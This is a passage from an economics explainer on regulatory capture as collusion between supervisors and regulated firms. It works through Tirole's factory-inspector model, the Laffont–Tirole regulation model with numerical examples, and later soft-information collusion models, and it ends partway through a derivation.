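# Regulatory capture as collusion between supervisor and regulated firm

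## Why a supervisor's information can be bought

Regulatory capture occurs when a public agency that oversees an industry comes to serve that industry instead of the public. Agency theory, the branch of economics that studies cases where one party acts for another and knows things the other does not, treats capture as a trade. The regulator learns something about a firm that the legislature does not know, and the firm rewards the regulator for keeping quiet.

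Take a legislature that has to decide what to pay a monopoly for supplying electricity. It would like to pay no more than the job costs, but its members cannot judge what the job costs. In the account that Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, gave of the American case, Congress lacks the time, resources and expertise to investigate a firm's technology, so it relies on an agency that has them. Economists call the legislature the *principal*, the party for whom supervision is done and who sets the contracts. The agency is the *supervisor*, which gathers information and reports it to the principal. The electricity company is the *agent*, the supervised party. (The vocabulary is unlucky: the agency is not the agent.)

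Suppose the company can do the job for 80 million a year if its technology is good and for 100 million if it is bad, and only the company knows which. A legislature that cannot do without electricity has to offer 100 million. If the technology is good, the company earns an extra 20 million. This is its *information rent*, the profit an agent keeps because the principal does not know something the agent knows. If the agency discovers that the technology is good, an honest report would cost the company that 20 million, so 20 million is the company's *stake*, the most it will pay for silence. A *side contract* is a hidden agreement about what the official will report and what the company will give in return. For example, the official might report that nothing was found, and in return the company finds the official a job.

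How the agency can use what it knows depends on whether it can prove it. *Hard evidence* is information that its holder can prove or hide but cannot forge, such as a cracked part that an inspector has found. *Soft information* is information that its holder can state but not prove, such as the inspector's impression that the managers are careless. Nobody can check that impression, so the inspector could just as easily report the opposite. An inspector with hard evidence can lie only by hiding it, but this lie is still useful because a legislature that hears "nothing found" cannot tell whether the search failed or the inspector hid the result.

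The contract between legislature and company also matters, because it determines how much the company has to hide. A *high-powered* contract makes the company bear its own costs. With a fixed price of 100, for example, it keeps every dollar it saves. A *low-powered* contract, such as cost-plus, reimburses most of what the company spends. Cost-plus leaves little rent to protect, but it also gives the company little reason to economise, so a job that could cost 80 may end up costing 95. This trade-off is central to Laffont and Tirole's model of regulation, published in its final form in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991).

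Earlier economists had explained why industries want to capture their regulators, but not why a regulator has anything to sell. In 1971 Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry as a rule acquires regulation for its own benefit. The state can give it subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Political parties supply this regulation in return for votes and resources. In 1976 Sam Peltzman extended the account to officials who weigh several interest groups against one another, so that business does not always win. Both theories explain regulation by demand, supply and political strength, and neither depends on the regulator knowing anything the legislature does not. Yet Congress can abolish an agency, cut its budget or hold embarrassing hearings about it. In Laffont and Tirole's model Congress can even dictate policy, and the agency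 controls only what Congress finds out. *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó's 2006 review of the field, describes this kind of model as a way into the "black box of influence and regulatory discretion". Stigler wrote in his last pages that a different railway commission would require rewarding commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers", but he did not ask how to design such a reward when the commissioners know more than the people paying them.

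### The inspector and the faulty pieces

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985) studies that design problem. The working paper, which became Tirole's 1986 article of the same title, covers any organisation with three tiers. Its examples range from governments and defence contractors to a restaurant's owner, maître d' and waiter, but it makes its argument mainly through an example from a factory.

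A worker makes pieces, some good and some faulty. Taking care reduces the share of faulty ones but is tiring. The owner can see neither the worker's care nor the faults, only that the pieces arrive. An inspector takes a sample of fixed size and counts the faulty pieces. The count is a rough measure of the worker's care, because luck affects both how many pieces turn out faulty and how many of those end up in the sample. The inspector then reports a number to the owner. She can report fewer faults than she found but not more, because the worker would ask to see the extra ones.

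Suppose first that the owner can observe and control every payment among the three. The owner can then learn everything the inspector knows for one modest wage. If the inspector earns the same wage whatever she reports, she gains nothing by lying. A flat wage also carries no risk, so the owner can set it at the lowest level that will keep her in the job. She still needs a reason to tell the truth, and a tiny bonus for each reported fault provides one, since she cannot invent faults to collect it. The worker's pay can then fall with the number of reported faults, just as it would if the owner had counted them.

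Now let the inspector and the worker strike a deal that the owner cannot see, after the owner has fixed their pay and before the work begins. What counts for the pair is their combined pay, since they can divide it as they like. Write W(r) for the combined pay when the inspector reports r faults. If the sample contains s faults, the pair can choose any report from 0 up to s, and they will choose the one that pays best:

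V(s) = the largest value of W(r) for r between 0 and s.

A bigger s gives the pair more reports to choose from, so V(s) never falls as s rises. The owner's scheme fails because care takes effort from the worker and tends to lower s, which never brings the pair more money. Under any pay schedule the owner picks, the pair's best deal therefore has the worker taking no care.

An invented example shows why cleverer pay schedules do not help. An inspector earns a flat 50, and a worker earns 100 minus 10 for each fault she reports. She finds five faults in her sample. If she reports them, the worker earns 50. If she reports none, he earns 100, so he can bribe her with 20 and both come out ahead. The owner might respond by paying the inspector a bounty of 10 for every fault she reports. Hiding five faults would then cost her exactly what it saves the worker, so no bribe could leave both better off.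 But the pair's combined pay is now 150 however many faults she reports. Before work starts, they can agree that she will give the worker her bounties, which cancels his fines, and he can stop taking care. A bounty of 15 is worse, because the pair then gain 5 from every reported fault.

So the owner may as well pay a flat sum, which makes the report useless and hiring an inspector pointless. When payments are hidden, no amount of money will buy the owner any of the information that one wage would buy in full if payments were visible.

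The result is extreme because the example is extreme. If the owner later observes something connected with quality, customer returns for instance, the inspector's pay can depend on that, and she has a reason to press the worker. Tirole says plainly that the uselessness of the supervisor is a feature of the example and not a general law. What he does take to be general is that the principal does better when it can set the terms between supervisor and agent than when those two settle them afterwards on their own. (In the regulation model of 1991 the legislature observes the firm's costs, and the supervisor's report keeps part of its value.)

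Secret deals cost the owner nothing in one case. The outcome must be in money and capture everything the owner cares about, and the inspector must be risk-neutral, meaning that she cares about her average income and not about how much it varies. The owner can then charge her a fixed fee and let her keep whatever the pieces earn, so she bears the loss if she covers up careless work. Her private arrangement with the worker becomes an employment contract, and the three tiers become two. Tirole connects this case with Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who in 1972 described the monitor of a team as its "residual claimant", the person who owns what is left after paying everyone else.

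Most supervisors are far from this position. A salaried inspector cannot absorb a factory's losses, so the owner has to shield her from them, and she then does not bear the losses from the faults she hides. The exception is even less useful for a public regulator. Nobody can give a commissioner the gains that the public gets from a well-run electricity company, and many of those gains have no agreed monetary value.

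Tirole argues that the inspector sides with the worker, rather than building a reputation for loyalty with the owner, because the worker can more easily check whether she has kept her word. He knows how much care he took, and often knows what she saw, so he can tell whether she delivered what he paid for. The owner sees only her reports, and would need a very long run of them to work out whether she is honest. Similarly, a regulated firm can see what its regulator has let pass, while the public mostly cannot.

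### What organisations do about it

In Tirole's model, a principal who expects collusion sets pay in advance so that the supervisor and agent end up no better off than they would be in other jobs, even though they are free to collude. The harm is poor work and unused knowledge, and there may be no bribe to find. Laffont and Tirole call attempts at capture the "tip of the iceberg". The larger part consists of the rules and policies that exist only because capture is possible.

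This is why Tirole's predictions concern how organisations are structured, not how often bribes occur. One prediction is that a principal will not let much of an agent's pay depend on a report that the agent can buy. Another is that supervisors who hand out rewards will often have a fixed amount to divide, such as a set number of promotions, or grades that count only relative to the class average. A foreman who cannot promote everyone cannot sell promotions to the whole crew, although he can still favour his friends.

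Organisations will also rely on impersonal rules. Tirole's example is a foreman who may not excuse a worker's absence, even when he alone knows that the reason is good. The rule wastes what the foreman knows, but his superiors can easily see whether he followed it, and without discretion he has no favours to trade.

No court enforces a side contract, so a supervisor and an agent can collude only if they trust each other, and trust takes time to build. Postings will therefore be short. Tirole points to large organisations that encourage or require their managers to change jobs, and to the French *grands corps*, elite bodies of civil servants whose members move between the organisations they work with. Long relationships, which economists had mostly praised for producing information and discouraging opportunism, also give supervisor and agent time to learn to cover for each other.

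The last prediction is that principals will bypass their own supervisors and bring in outsiders such as independent auditors, consulting firms and visiting officials. Outsiders have had little chance to form attachments, but they are expensive and often see less than an insider would. They also need supervision themselves, and Tirole remarks that people in every country know a special police corps to check the police does not solve everything.

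Tirole described the support for these predictions as "casual observation", which is about right. He had some direct evidence that supervisors side with the people they supervise. The sociologist Michel Crozier, in studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly published in 1963, had found that it was very hard to get information from foremen about their own shops and that they mostly sided with their workers. Oliver Williamson had written in 1967 that the US Department of Defense usually sided with its contractors when it reported to Congress. These accounts describe particular institutions and do not measure how much information supervisors withheld or what anyone gave them in return.

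The indirect evidence is weaker, because each pattern has a rival explanation, several of which Tirole supplied himself. Pay may depend little on performance because workers dislike risk. Firms may move managers around to relieve boredom and teach them new work. Rules that protect the owner from a boss who is too friendly with workers can also protect workers from a spiteful boss. Counting bribes wouldn't settle the matter either, because if the theory is right, a careful principal designs the organisation so that few bribes are worth paying.

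The theory comes first, starting with Laffont and Tirole's model of a regulated monopoly. It then covers supervisors who cannot prove what they know, cases with several supervisors, and supervisors who are rewarded with jobs and favours. The evidence follows: experiments with auditors, tax inspectors and bribes, data on regulators' careers, and one documented case, the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The last part covers AI, first the outside evaluators who depend on developers for information and then AI systems as the supervised party.

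## The Laffont–Tirole model, step by step

The owner of Tirole's factory sees only its output, but a legislature that regulates a monopoly usually knows more because it can audit the firm's accounts. The accounts show how much the firm spent, but not whether high spending comes from poor technology or from managers who are not trying. In 1986 Laffont and Tirole worked out how a government should pay such a firm without help from a regulatory agency. Two years later they added an agency that can investigate the firm's technology and may hide what it finds.

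### Who knows what

The firm produces a quantity q at a cost of

C = (β − e)q.

The parameter β describes the firm's technology and is low for an efficient firm and high for an inefficient one. The difference between the two values is Δβ, and everyone agrees that the firm is efficient with probability ν. Managers put effort e into cutting costs. They dislike effort, and ψ(e) is the amount of money that would just compensate them for it, which rises at an increasing rate with e. Congress, the principal, reimburses the firm's cost, collects the revenue from customers and pays the firm an additional amount t. The firm's rent is therefore U = t − ψ(e), which must be at least zero or the firm would refuse the contract.

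Congress observes the cost and the output but neither β nor e. With probability p, the agency finds hard evidence of the firm's type, good or bad; otherwise it finds nothing. The agency can lie only by hiding evidence, and the firm knows what the agency has found.

First, the firm learns its technology, and the agency receives any information it will get. Congress then announces how each one's pay will depend on the cost, the output and the agency's report. Next, the firm and the agency may agree on a side contract. Finally, the agency reports, the firm chooses its effort, and Congress pays them.

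The model also includes the *shadow cost of public funds*, λ. Taxes distort what people do, so raising one dollar costs society 1 + λ dollars. Congress in this model is benevolent and adds up everyone's welfare, including the firm's. A dollar of rent therefore makes taxpayers worse off by 1 + λ and the firm better off by 1, which leaves a net loss of λ. The same is true of anything the agency earns above its ordinary salary. If λ were zero, Congress would not mind paying rents and would have no use for an agency.

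### What the efficient firm earns from its secret

In an invented example, suppose output is fixed at one unit and ψ(e) = e²/2. Let β be 2 for an efficient firm and 2.4 for an inefficient one, so Δβ = 0.4. The two types are equally likely (ν = 1/2), and λ = 1/3.

Suppose first that Congress knows the firm's type. One more unit of effort saves one unit of cost and adds e to the managers' discomfort, so the best effort is 1 for both types. The efficient firm then produces at a cost of 1 and the inefficient firm at 1.4. Congress pays either type ψ(1) = 0.5 to compensate for this effort, so neither earns a rent.

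If Congress does not know the type and offers the same two contracts anyway, the efficient firm will claim to be inefficient. It can reach the cost of 1.4 with an effort of only 0.6, which costs its managers 0.18. It still collects 0.5, so it pockets 0.32. In general, an efficient firm can match an inefficient one by working less hard by Δβ. If Congress asks the inefficient firm for effort e, the efficient firm can earn

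Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

by imitating it. To stop the imitation, Congress has to let the efficient firm earn this much when it tells the truth. In the example Φ(e) = e²/2 − (e − 0.4)²/2 = 0.4e − 0.08.

The efficient firm's rent rises with the effort that Congress asks of the *inefficient* firm. Congress can therefore reduce the rent by asking less effort of a firm that says its technology is bad. It has no reason to ask less of the efficient firm, because the inefficient firm doesn't want the efficient firm's contract.

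How far should it go? Giving up a little of the inefficient firm's effort wastes 1 − e per unit of effort, the cost saving forgone less the discomfort avoided. Since Congress pays for both, society loses 1 + λ times that amount, but only if the firm really is inefficient. If the firm is efficient, the rent falls by 0.4 per unit of effort, and each unit of rent saved is worth λ. Congress stops where the expected loss equals the expected gain:

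(1 − ν)(1 + λ)(1 − e) = νλΔβ.

Substituting the numbers gives 1/2 × 4/3 × (1 − e) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 0.4, so 1 − e = 0.10 and e = 0.90. The efficient firm's rent is 0.4 × 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.28. The inefficient firm now gets 0.405 for producing at a cost of 1.5. An efficient firm that imitated it would exert effort 0.5, at a discomfort of 0.125, and keep the same rent, 0.405 − 0.125 = 0.28.

Effort in this example also measures how high-powered a contract is, because with this ψ a firm chooses an effort equal to the share it keeps of each dollar it saves. Under a fixed price, the firm keeps all its savings and chooses an effort of 1. If it keeps 90 cents of each dollar, it chooses 0.90.

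The model up to this point is the theory of 1986. The Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on Tirole's work concludes from it that wastefully high costs are not necessarily a sign of badly designed regulation. The paper also reports that US telephone companies under price caps, which are high-powered, on average charged lower rates and earned higher profits than companies whose rates followed their costs. The trade-off predicts this pattern, but the paper warns that efficient companies may be the ones that end up with price caps. In response to the complaint that no regulator could tune contracts so finely, it notes that in a common version of the model, a simple choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement secures at least three quarters of the gains from the ideal scheme.

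An incorruptible agency would improve matters. Congress would pay it a flat salary, and with probability p the agency would learn the firm's type and could use the full-information contracts. The contracts with effort 0.90 and rent 0.28 would apply only when the agency found nothing.

### The price of silence

The firm can now make a secret offer to the agency. Giving the agency one dollar's worth of benefit costs the firm 1 + λf dollars, where λf is the firm's transfer cost. The transfer cost reflects the risk of prosecution and the official's preference for cash over entertainment of the same price. Laffont and Tirole also include the official's discomfort at betraying the public.

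An inefficient firm will not pay the agency to hide or reveal evidence of its type, because it earns no rent whether the agency proves its type or reports nothing. When the agency proves the firm's type, Congress pays the firm exactly enough to cover the effort Congress demands. In the example, the firm would work harder in that case and receive more for it, but its profit would be zero in both cases.

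Evidence that the firm is efficient is a different matter. Once Congress sees it, the rent of Φ(e) disappears. The firm's stake is therefore Φ(e), and Congress has to make the agency's silence cost more than that. Suppose it promises the agency a reward for producing evidence of efficiency. An agency that hides the evidence gives up this reward, so the firm would have to make good the loss, at 1 + λf dollars for each dollar. No deal is possible if

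(1 + λf) × reward ≥ Φ(e).

With λf = 1, the agency receives only half of what the firm spends on a bribe. To protect a rent of 0.28, the firm could therefore offer the agency at most 0.14, so a reward of 0.14 is enough to prevent collusion. At this reward collusion yields no gains, so it does not matter how the firm and the agency would have divided them. Congress pays no reward for the other two reports, "inefficient" and "nothing found", because nobody would bribe the agency to prevent them.

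Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, restate the published model in a simpler setting that leaves out the firm's effort and has the regulator control its price. They also find that the reward, multiplied by one plus the transfer cost, must cover the rent the firm would lose if the evidence were revealed. In their version, Congress reduces this rent by setting a higher price for the high-cost firm, which lowers the quantity on which a low-cost firm could profit by imitating it.

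Congress could instead save the reward and let the firm bribe the agency to stay silent. Congress would then never learn when the firm is efficient, and would do no better than without an agency. Armstrong and Sappington show that paying the agency to be honest is better as long as society values the regulator's income at least as highly as the firm's profit. In the example, Congress spends 0.14 to recover 0.28.

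### Why a better-informed agency means weaker incentives

The reward itself is a cost, and its size depends on the rent. That gives Congress a second reason to reduce the effort it asks of a firm that appears inefficient. Weaker incentives now save money in two situations. If the firm is efficient and the agency has found nothing, which has probability (1 − p)ν, Congress pays less rent. If the firm is efficient and the agency has the evidence, which has probability pν, Congress pays a smaller reward. The wasted effort still occurs in only one situation, when the firm is inefficient and the agency has found nothing. The balance becomes

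(1 − p)(1 − ν)(1 + λ)(1 − e) = λΔβ × [(1 − p)ν + pν/(1 + λf)].

Suppose the agency finds evidence half the time, so p = 1/2. The left side is 1/4 × 4/3 × (1 − e), or (1 − e)/3. The right side is 1/3 × 0.4 × (1/4 + 1/8), or 0.05. So 1 − e = 0.15, and effort falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The rent is 0.4 × 0.85 − 0.08 = 0.26, and the reward is half of that, 0.13.

If a larger budget raises p to 0.8, the left side shrinks to 0.1 × 4/3 × (1 − e), because an inefficient firm now rarely faces an agency without evidence. The right side is 1/3 × 0.4 × (0.1 + 0.2), or 0.04. So 1 − e = 0.30, and effort drops to 0.70. The rent is 0.20 and the reward is 0.10.

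| Situation | Effort of the inefficient firm when there is no evidence | Rent of the efficient firm when there is no evidence | Reward for evidence of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorruptible agency, any p | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0 |
| p = 0.5, bribes half wasted (λf = 1) | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| p = 0.5, no waste in bribes (λf = 0) | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| p = 0.8, bribes half wasted (λf = 1) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

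Surprisingly, a better-informed agency leads to weaker incentives. This is because Congress chooses the contract for the "nothing found" case partly for its effect on what it must pay in the other cases. When the agency usually has evidence, Congress seldom uses that contract, so weakening its incentives does little damage. But the contract still determines how much the firm would pay to be treated as if nothing had been found, and hence the reward Congress must pay every time the agency proves the firm efficient. Congress therefore accepts weaker incentives in the rarely used contract to reduce that reward.

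The agency is still worth more when it knows more. The losses given here are relative to a Congress that knows everything, and they exclude the agency's ordinary salary. With no agency, the loss in the example is 0.050. An agency with p = 0.5 would halve this to 0.025 if it were incorruptible. If it is corruptible, the loss is 0.036, made up of 0.004 from wasted effort, 0.022 from rents and 0.011 from rewards (the parts are rounded). With p = 0.8, the loss is 0.010 if the agency is incorruptible and 0.026 if it is not. The threat of capture thus removes a good part of the value of supervision, but far from all of it.

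Average effort rises too. With p = 0.8, an inefficient firm works at full effort in four cases out of five and at 0.70 in the fifth, for an average of 0.94, compared with 0.925 when p = 0.5. A test of the theory on real contracts would have to examine cases where the regulator reported no evidence, since incentives are weakened only then.

The size of these effects depends heavily on λ. Laffont and Tirole put it at about 0.3 for the United States. Armstrong and Sappington, citing a later book by Laffont, give a similar figure for developed countries and a figure well above 1 for poorer countries. At λ = 1, with p = 0.5 and λf = 1, effort in the example would be 0.80 with an incorruptible agency and 0.70 with a corruptible one.

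### No bribes, and a poorer firm

Nobody pays a bribe under these contracts. Laffont and Tirole prove that, as long as the evidence is hard, Congress cannot do better by tolerating a few bribes and paying the agency less. If the firm gives the agency 0.13 to hide the evidence, the bribe costs the firm 0.26 when λf = 1. Congress could instead pay the agency 0.13 for showing the evidence and pay the firm 0.26 less. The firm and the agency would be as well off as with the bribe, and Congress would keep the 0.13 that the bribe wasted.

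This is the *collusion-proofness principle*. Whatever a principal can achieve with a scheme that leads to side contracts, it can also achieve with one that leaves nothing to gain from them. The proof relies on the fact that a supervisor and firm with hard evidence can always act as if they had none, but cannot produce evidence they don't have. Congress therefore has to guard only against the concealment of evidence, and it can verify any evidence it is shown.

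The firm is worse off for being able to corrupt the agency. Its rent when the agency has no evidence falls from 0.28 to 0.26, and it still gets nothing when there is evidence. Armstrong and Sappington remark that this is strange, since a firm facing an unguarded regulator would obviously profit from being able to bribe him. The firm loses because of the way Congress protects itself. The agency gains, because Congress now pays it extra for evidence that it would otherwise have handed over for its salary.

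The prediction that the threat of capture makes contracts low-powered is hard to confirm, because a low-powered contract, such as cost-plus, may be a defence against capture or just a poor contract. The Nobel Prize background paper cites an estimate by Philippe Gagnepain and Marc Ivaldi, published in 2002, that cost-plus contracts in French public transport reduced welfare because operators did too little to cut costs.

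### Groups that gain from ignorance

So far only the firm has had an interest in the agency's report. Laffont and Tirole next let output vary and suppose that production pollutes. The people near the plant suffer from the pollution but neither buy the product nor pay the taxes that support it. These people, whom Laffont and Tirole call environmentalists, want the plant to produce less.

These neighbours have a reason to hide the evidence that the firm itself does not care about. If the agency proves that the firm is inefficient, Congress demands full effort, which lowers the cost of each unit, and the plant produces more. If the agency reports nothing, the inefficient firm faces weaker incentives, its costs stay higher, and it produces less. Write D for the damage from pollution and λe for the environmentalists' own transfer cost, which includes the trouble of organising. Congress then needs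 a second reward, for evidence of inefficiency, that satisfies

(1 + λe) × reward ≥ D(output with evidence) − D(output without evidence).

As before, Congress tries to reduce the stake by bringing the two outputs closer together, lowering the first and raising the second. Effort cuts the cost of every unit, so it is worth more when output is higher. Because Congress has raised the inefficient firm's output in the "nothing found" case, it also asks that firm for more effort. This increases the efficient firm's rent Φ(e), so the polluter earns more when the environmentalists are better organised.

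The help is mutual. When the firm can bribe the agency more easily, Congress offers weaker incentives, which lead to higher costs, less output and cleaner air. Laffont and Tirole call the two groups "objective accomplices" because both do better when Congress does not know the plant's technology, even though they want opposite things from the plant. The damage they do adds up, whereas one might expect such opponents to hold each other in check in a theory where lobbies compete for favours.

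Consumers, by contrast, want high output, which requires a well-informed Congress. The agency can only withhold information, so it has nothing to sell them. It could threaten to hide evidence unless they paid, but the threat is not credible because the agency would lose its reward by carrying it out. An official who supervised many firms might carry it out anyway to build a reputation. A group's power therefore depends on whether it benefits from poorly informed regulation, as well as on its money and organisation.

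An interest group can have power over one decision and none over another. Suppose that output is fixed and the firm can install equipment to clean up its smoke, at a cost that only it knows. The environmentalists now want as much cleaning as possible. Congress will order more cleaning if it knows the cost, so the environmentalists gain nothing when the agency hides that information, and they have no influence over the agency. Laffont and Tirole make a similar comparison for welfare benefits. The poor want generous benefits, while the rich, who pay for them, save money when the programme is badly run. In the model, this gives the rich more power, regardless of how much each side can spend.

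All this depends on the evidence being hard and on consumers having no information of their own. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that organised groups may do good by acting as watchdogs and bringing facts to Congress.

In one variant, Congress removes the stake in collusion. A firm serves two groups of customers, and only the firm and the customers know which group is cheaper to serve. Ideally the cheaper group would pay a lower price, but the other group could then bribe the firm to misreport which group is which. Lying raises the firm's costs, but if the cost difference between the groups is small, any price gap gains the customers much more than the lie costs the firm. Congress therefore charges everyone the same price. A uniform tariff that looks like a mistake about costs may be there to prevent arguments about who is cheap to serve. When the cost difference is large, lying is too expensive,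 and the prices can differ as they should.

### Doing without the firm

So far we have assumed that Congress needs the product whatever it costs. If Congress can do without it, it has a cruder option: announce that it will buy only at the efficient firm's cost, and let production stop if the firm turns out to be inefficient. The efficient firm can then no longer gain by pretending to be inefficient. It earns no rent, so it has no reason to bribe anyone, and the agency's report becomes irrelevant.

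Under this policy, the public sometimes goes without something worth having. The threat of capture makes that loss easier to accept, because it makes the alternative worse while leaving the loss from shutdown unchanged. Shutdown therefore becomes more attractive as interest groups become better organised.

This can reverse the result about environmentalists. When production is essential, their pressure raises the firm's rent. If shutdown is possible, more pressure may lead Congress to choose it, which eliminates the rent. So the polluter and the environmentalists remain allies only as long as Congress cannot credibly choose shutdown. Rents disappear completely only in a model with two types of firm. With several types, the firms efficient enough to stay open would still differ in efficiency, and the agency would still have something to find out.

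### How much rests on the assumptions

Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. For example, the transfer cost need not be a constant proportion of the bribe. Most of the results hold as long as a group can deliver more to the agency when its stake is larger and less when its transfer cost is higher. This is true of a lobby that has to collect contributions from many members at a fixed cost per member.

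The limit on punishing the agency matters more. In the model, Congress must pay the agency at least its ordinary salary whatever it reports. Armstrong and Sappington point out in a footnote that without this limit the threat of capture might cost nothing. In the example with p = 0.5, the agency finds evidence of efficiency a quarter of the time. To keep effort at 0.90, Congress needs a gap of 0.14 between the pay for that report and the pay for any other. Without the limit, it could pay a bonus of 0.105 for that report and cut pay by 0.035 in the other three quarters of cases. The bonus and the cuts average out to zero, so an agency that cared only about its average income would accept, and Congress would get honest reports at no expected cost.

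Laffont and Tirole rule this out through timing. The agency already knows what it has found when it sees the contract, and an agency that has found nothing would resign rather than take the cut. They also consider contracts that the parties sign before anyone has learned anything. The results still hold if the agency and the firm are so averse to risk that they care only about the worst outcome. Real officials are somewhere between that extreme and indifference to risk. But few of them would take a job in which their pay fell every time an honest search turned up nothing, so extreme risk aversion seems closer to the truth than indifference.

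The model also takes the agency's diligence as given. The probability p depends on the agency's budget, not on how hard its staff look. In 1987, Joel Demski and David Sappington studied a regulator who must be motivated to look, but in their model the firm does not try to influence him.

No court enforces the side contract, but Laffont and Tirole assume that it holds. In their proof the firm and the agency can bind themselves, for instance by agreeing on a large penalty for whichever breaks the deal. The model allows for the difficulties of making such a deal mainly through the transfer cost. An official who half expects to be cheated will want a bigger promise, which for Congress has the same effect as a higher λf. In the example with p = 0.5, raising λf to 3 brings effort back up to 0.875 and reduces the reward to about 0.07. As bribery becomes impossible, the outcome approaches that of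 the incorruptible agency. Full enforceability is therefore the worst case for Congress, and a scheme that prevents collusion in that case will also prevent it when the parties trust each other less. The model cannot explain where their trust comes from or how Congress might undermine it.

The model's boldest assumption is that Congress is benevolent. Legislators receive campaign contributions too, and Laffont and Tirole call the assumption an oversimplification. They defend it in three ways. First, analysis has to start somewhere, and a model of agency politics alone already yields a good deal of insight. Second, the "agency" could stand for the regulator together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" for the rest of the legislature. Third, the same method would work for a Congress that wanted something other than social welfare, provided it still wanted to control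 the outcome.

The second defence is the strongest, because it puts the corruptible legislators where the model can account for them. But it does not solve the problem that Laffont and Tirole themselves identify. A benevolent Congress would never want limits on its own powers, so the model cannot explain why laws and constitutions restrict what public decision makers may do.

Laffont and Tirole took up this question in a companion paper published in 1990. There the benevolent actors are one level higher up, "founding fathers" who write a constitution but cannot foresee the technologies it will apply to. A single agency regulates the firm. It knows the firm's costs but cannot prove them, and it may collude with the firm. The paper was prompted by the puzzle of why regulators of American electricity and telephone companies are not allowed to give the companies public money, although a benevolent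 regulator would find this power useful.

Forbidding transfers gives consumers a reason to check on the regulator. Suppose that only the firm's fixed cost, such as the cost of its network, is uncertain. A regulator who may use public money sets a price based on the cost of supplying one more unit and pays for the network out of taxes. The price is then the same whether the network was cheap or expensive, so consumers have no reason to investigate an inflated claim. In the model, the agency always lies in this case and nobody catches it. If transfers are forbidden, customers have to pay for the network through the price. An inflated claim then raises their bills, which gives them a reason to investigate it and go to court.

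Consumers will not investigate every time, because investigating costs money and would be pointless if the agency were always honest. The agency lies some of the time, and consumers investigate some of the time. How often consumers investigate depends on the agency's official income, which it forfeits if they catch it lying. In the earlier example, the firm's rent is Φ(1) = 0.32 and the agency can get a bribe of 0.16. If the agency's income is also 0.16, consumers investigate half the time. If its income is 0.48, they investigate a quarter of the time, because the agency has more to lose. Higher official pay can therefore partly replace investigation by consumers.

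A ban on transfers makes sense when consumers can investigate cheaply. It does more harm than good when there is little uncertainty about costs, since the regulator then has little to hide and the ban still distorts prices. Both results come from comparing only two institutions under a special assumption about costs. Laffont and Tirole say they have no satisfactory theory of incomplete constitutions, and note that a public auditor could replace the consumers and change the comparison. They also assume that the founding fathers are benevolent, as they assumed earlier for Congress.

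The companion paper shows, however, that the absence of bribes in the main model depends heavily on Congress's ability to tie the agency's pay to each possible report. Congress can do this because it knows in advance what the agency might find. In the companion paper, the founding fathers can only fix a salary and threaten to take it away. Under their constitution, some regulators take bribes, and some of those go unpunished.

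## When the supervisor cannot prove what it knows

The rewards in Laffont and Tirole's model work only because the agency must present evidence, which it cannot invent. If it could be rewarded without evidence, it could claim the reward every time.

The electricity company can do the job for either 80 or 100. If a bribe loses half its value on the way to the official, a reward of 10 for reporting "80" is enough to keep her from taking one to stay silent. But an official who has found nothing can now report "80" too. If her guess is right, the company accepts the lower price and she collects 10. If it is wrong, the company refuses to produce and the public has no electricity, but she loses nothing.

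People in organisations do invent findings. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (Baliga, 1999) takes examples from Melville Dalton's 1959 study of American managers. At one plant, middle managers understated their costs because a good cost record helped their careers, while others invented employees to inflate theirs. In one series of vats the solution was about three times as strong as it should have been, yet the chemists' daily samples always matched the laboratory ideal.

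### Asking both of them

Tirole had conjectured in 1986 that soft information becomes useless once supervisor and agent collude. Baliga showed that it need not, provided that the company knows what the official has found. The legislature can then ask both at the same time and pay according to the two answers:

| The two answers | Company receives | Official receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both "nothing found" | 100 | 0 |
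| Both "80" | 80 | 10 |
| Different | 0 | 0 |

Neither can gain by lying alone, because the answers would then differ. Suppose the official has discovered that the job costs 80. If both say "nothing found", the company gains 20, but only 10 of that can reach the official, who gives up 10 by lying. If she has found nothing, a joint answer of "80" would bring her 10 and cost the company 20. The pair therefore cannot profit by lying, and the legislature pays exactly what it would pay for hard evidence. The legislature might bribe one of them to contradict the other, since it would then owe nothing. Baliga prevents this by making the legislature forfeit a large sum whenever the answers differ.

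The scheme's weak spot is that honest answers are not the only stable outcome. If the company is sure to answer "nothing found", the official earns nothing no matter what she says, so she may as well agree. The company prefers this outcome to honest answers.

Baliga's official also never makes mistakes, since she either finds the truth or finds nothing. In *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*, Cont lets the supervisor err and the firm vary its effort. An efficient firm that the supervisor mistakes for an inefficient one earns a large rent, so the two would like her to report that the firm is inefficient even when she has not found this. Hard evidence would prevent that false report. Soft information is therefore worth less than hard evidence, and it has value only if the supervisor is right often enough. If bribes lose half their value, her findings must be right more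 than two thirds of the time. Any chance of error makes soft information worthless when bribes lose none of their value.

### A side contract with a firm she cannot read

Both schemes depend on bribes losing value, and both take that loss as given. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, looked for an obstacle to collusion within the deal. In their model, bribes keep their full value and side contracts are binding. The only obstacle is that the supervisor does not know the firm's cost and has seen only a signal of it, which may mislead her. The firm knows both its cost and her signal, and the principal knows neither.

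The principal offers contracts to the supervisor and the firm, and each accepts or refuses. The supervisor then offers the firm a side contract, which it can accept or refuse but not negotiate. The side contract sets what the two will report, depending on what the firm tells the supervisor about its cost, and what one will pay the other. If the firm refuses, each reports independently.

In an invented example, an efficient firm spends 1 per unit and an inefficient firm spends 2. The two types are equally likely, and the supervisor's signal ("looks efficient" or "looks inefficient") is right two times out of three. The principal values the last of q units at 10 − q.

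Suppose first that the supervisor is honest. An efficient firm that poses as inefficient pockets 1 on every unit, so its rent equals the number of units that the principal orders from an *inefficient* firm. To limit the rent, the principal orders fewer units from a firm that says it is inefficient. The best order satisfies

value of the last unit = 2 + (odds that the firm is efficient, given the signal) × 1.

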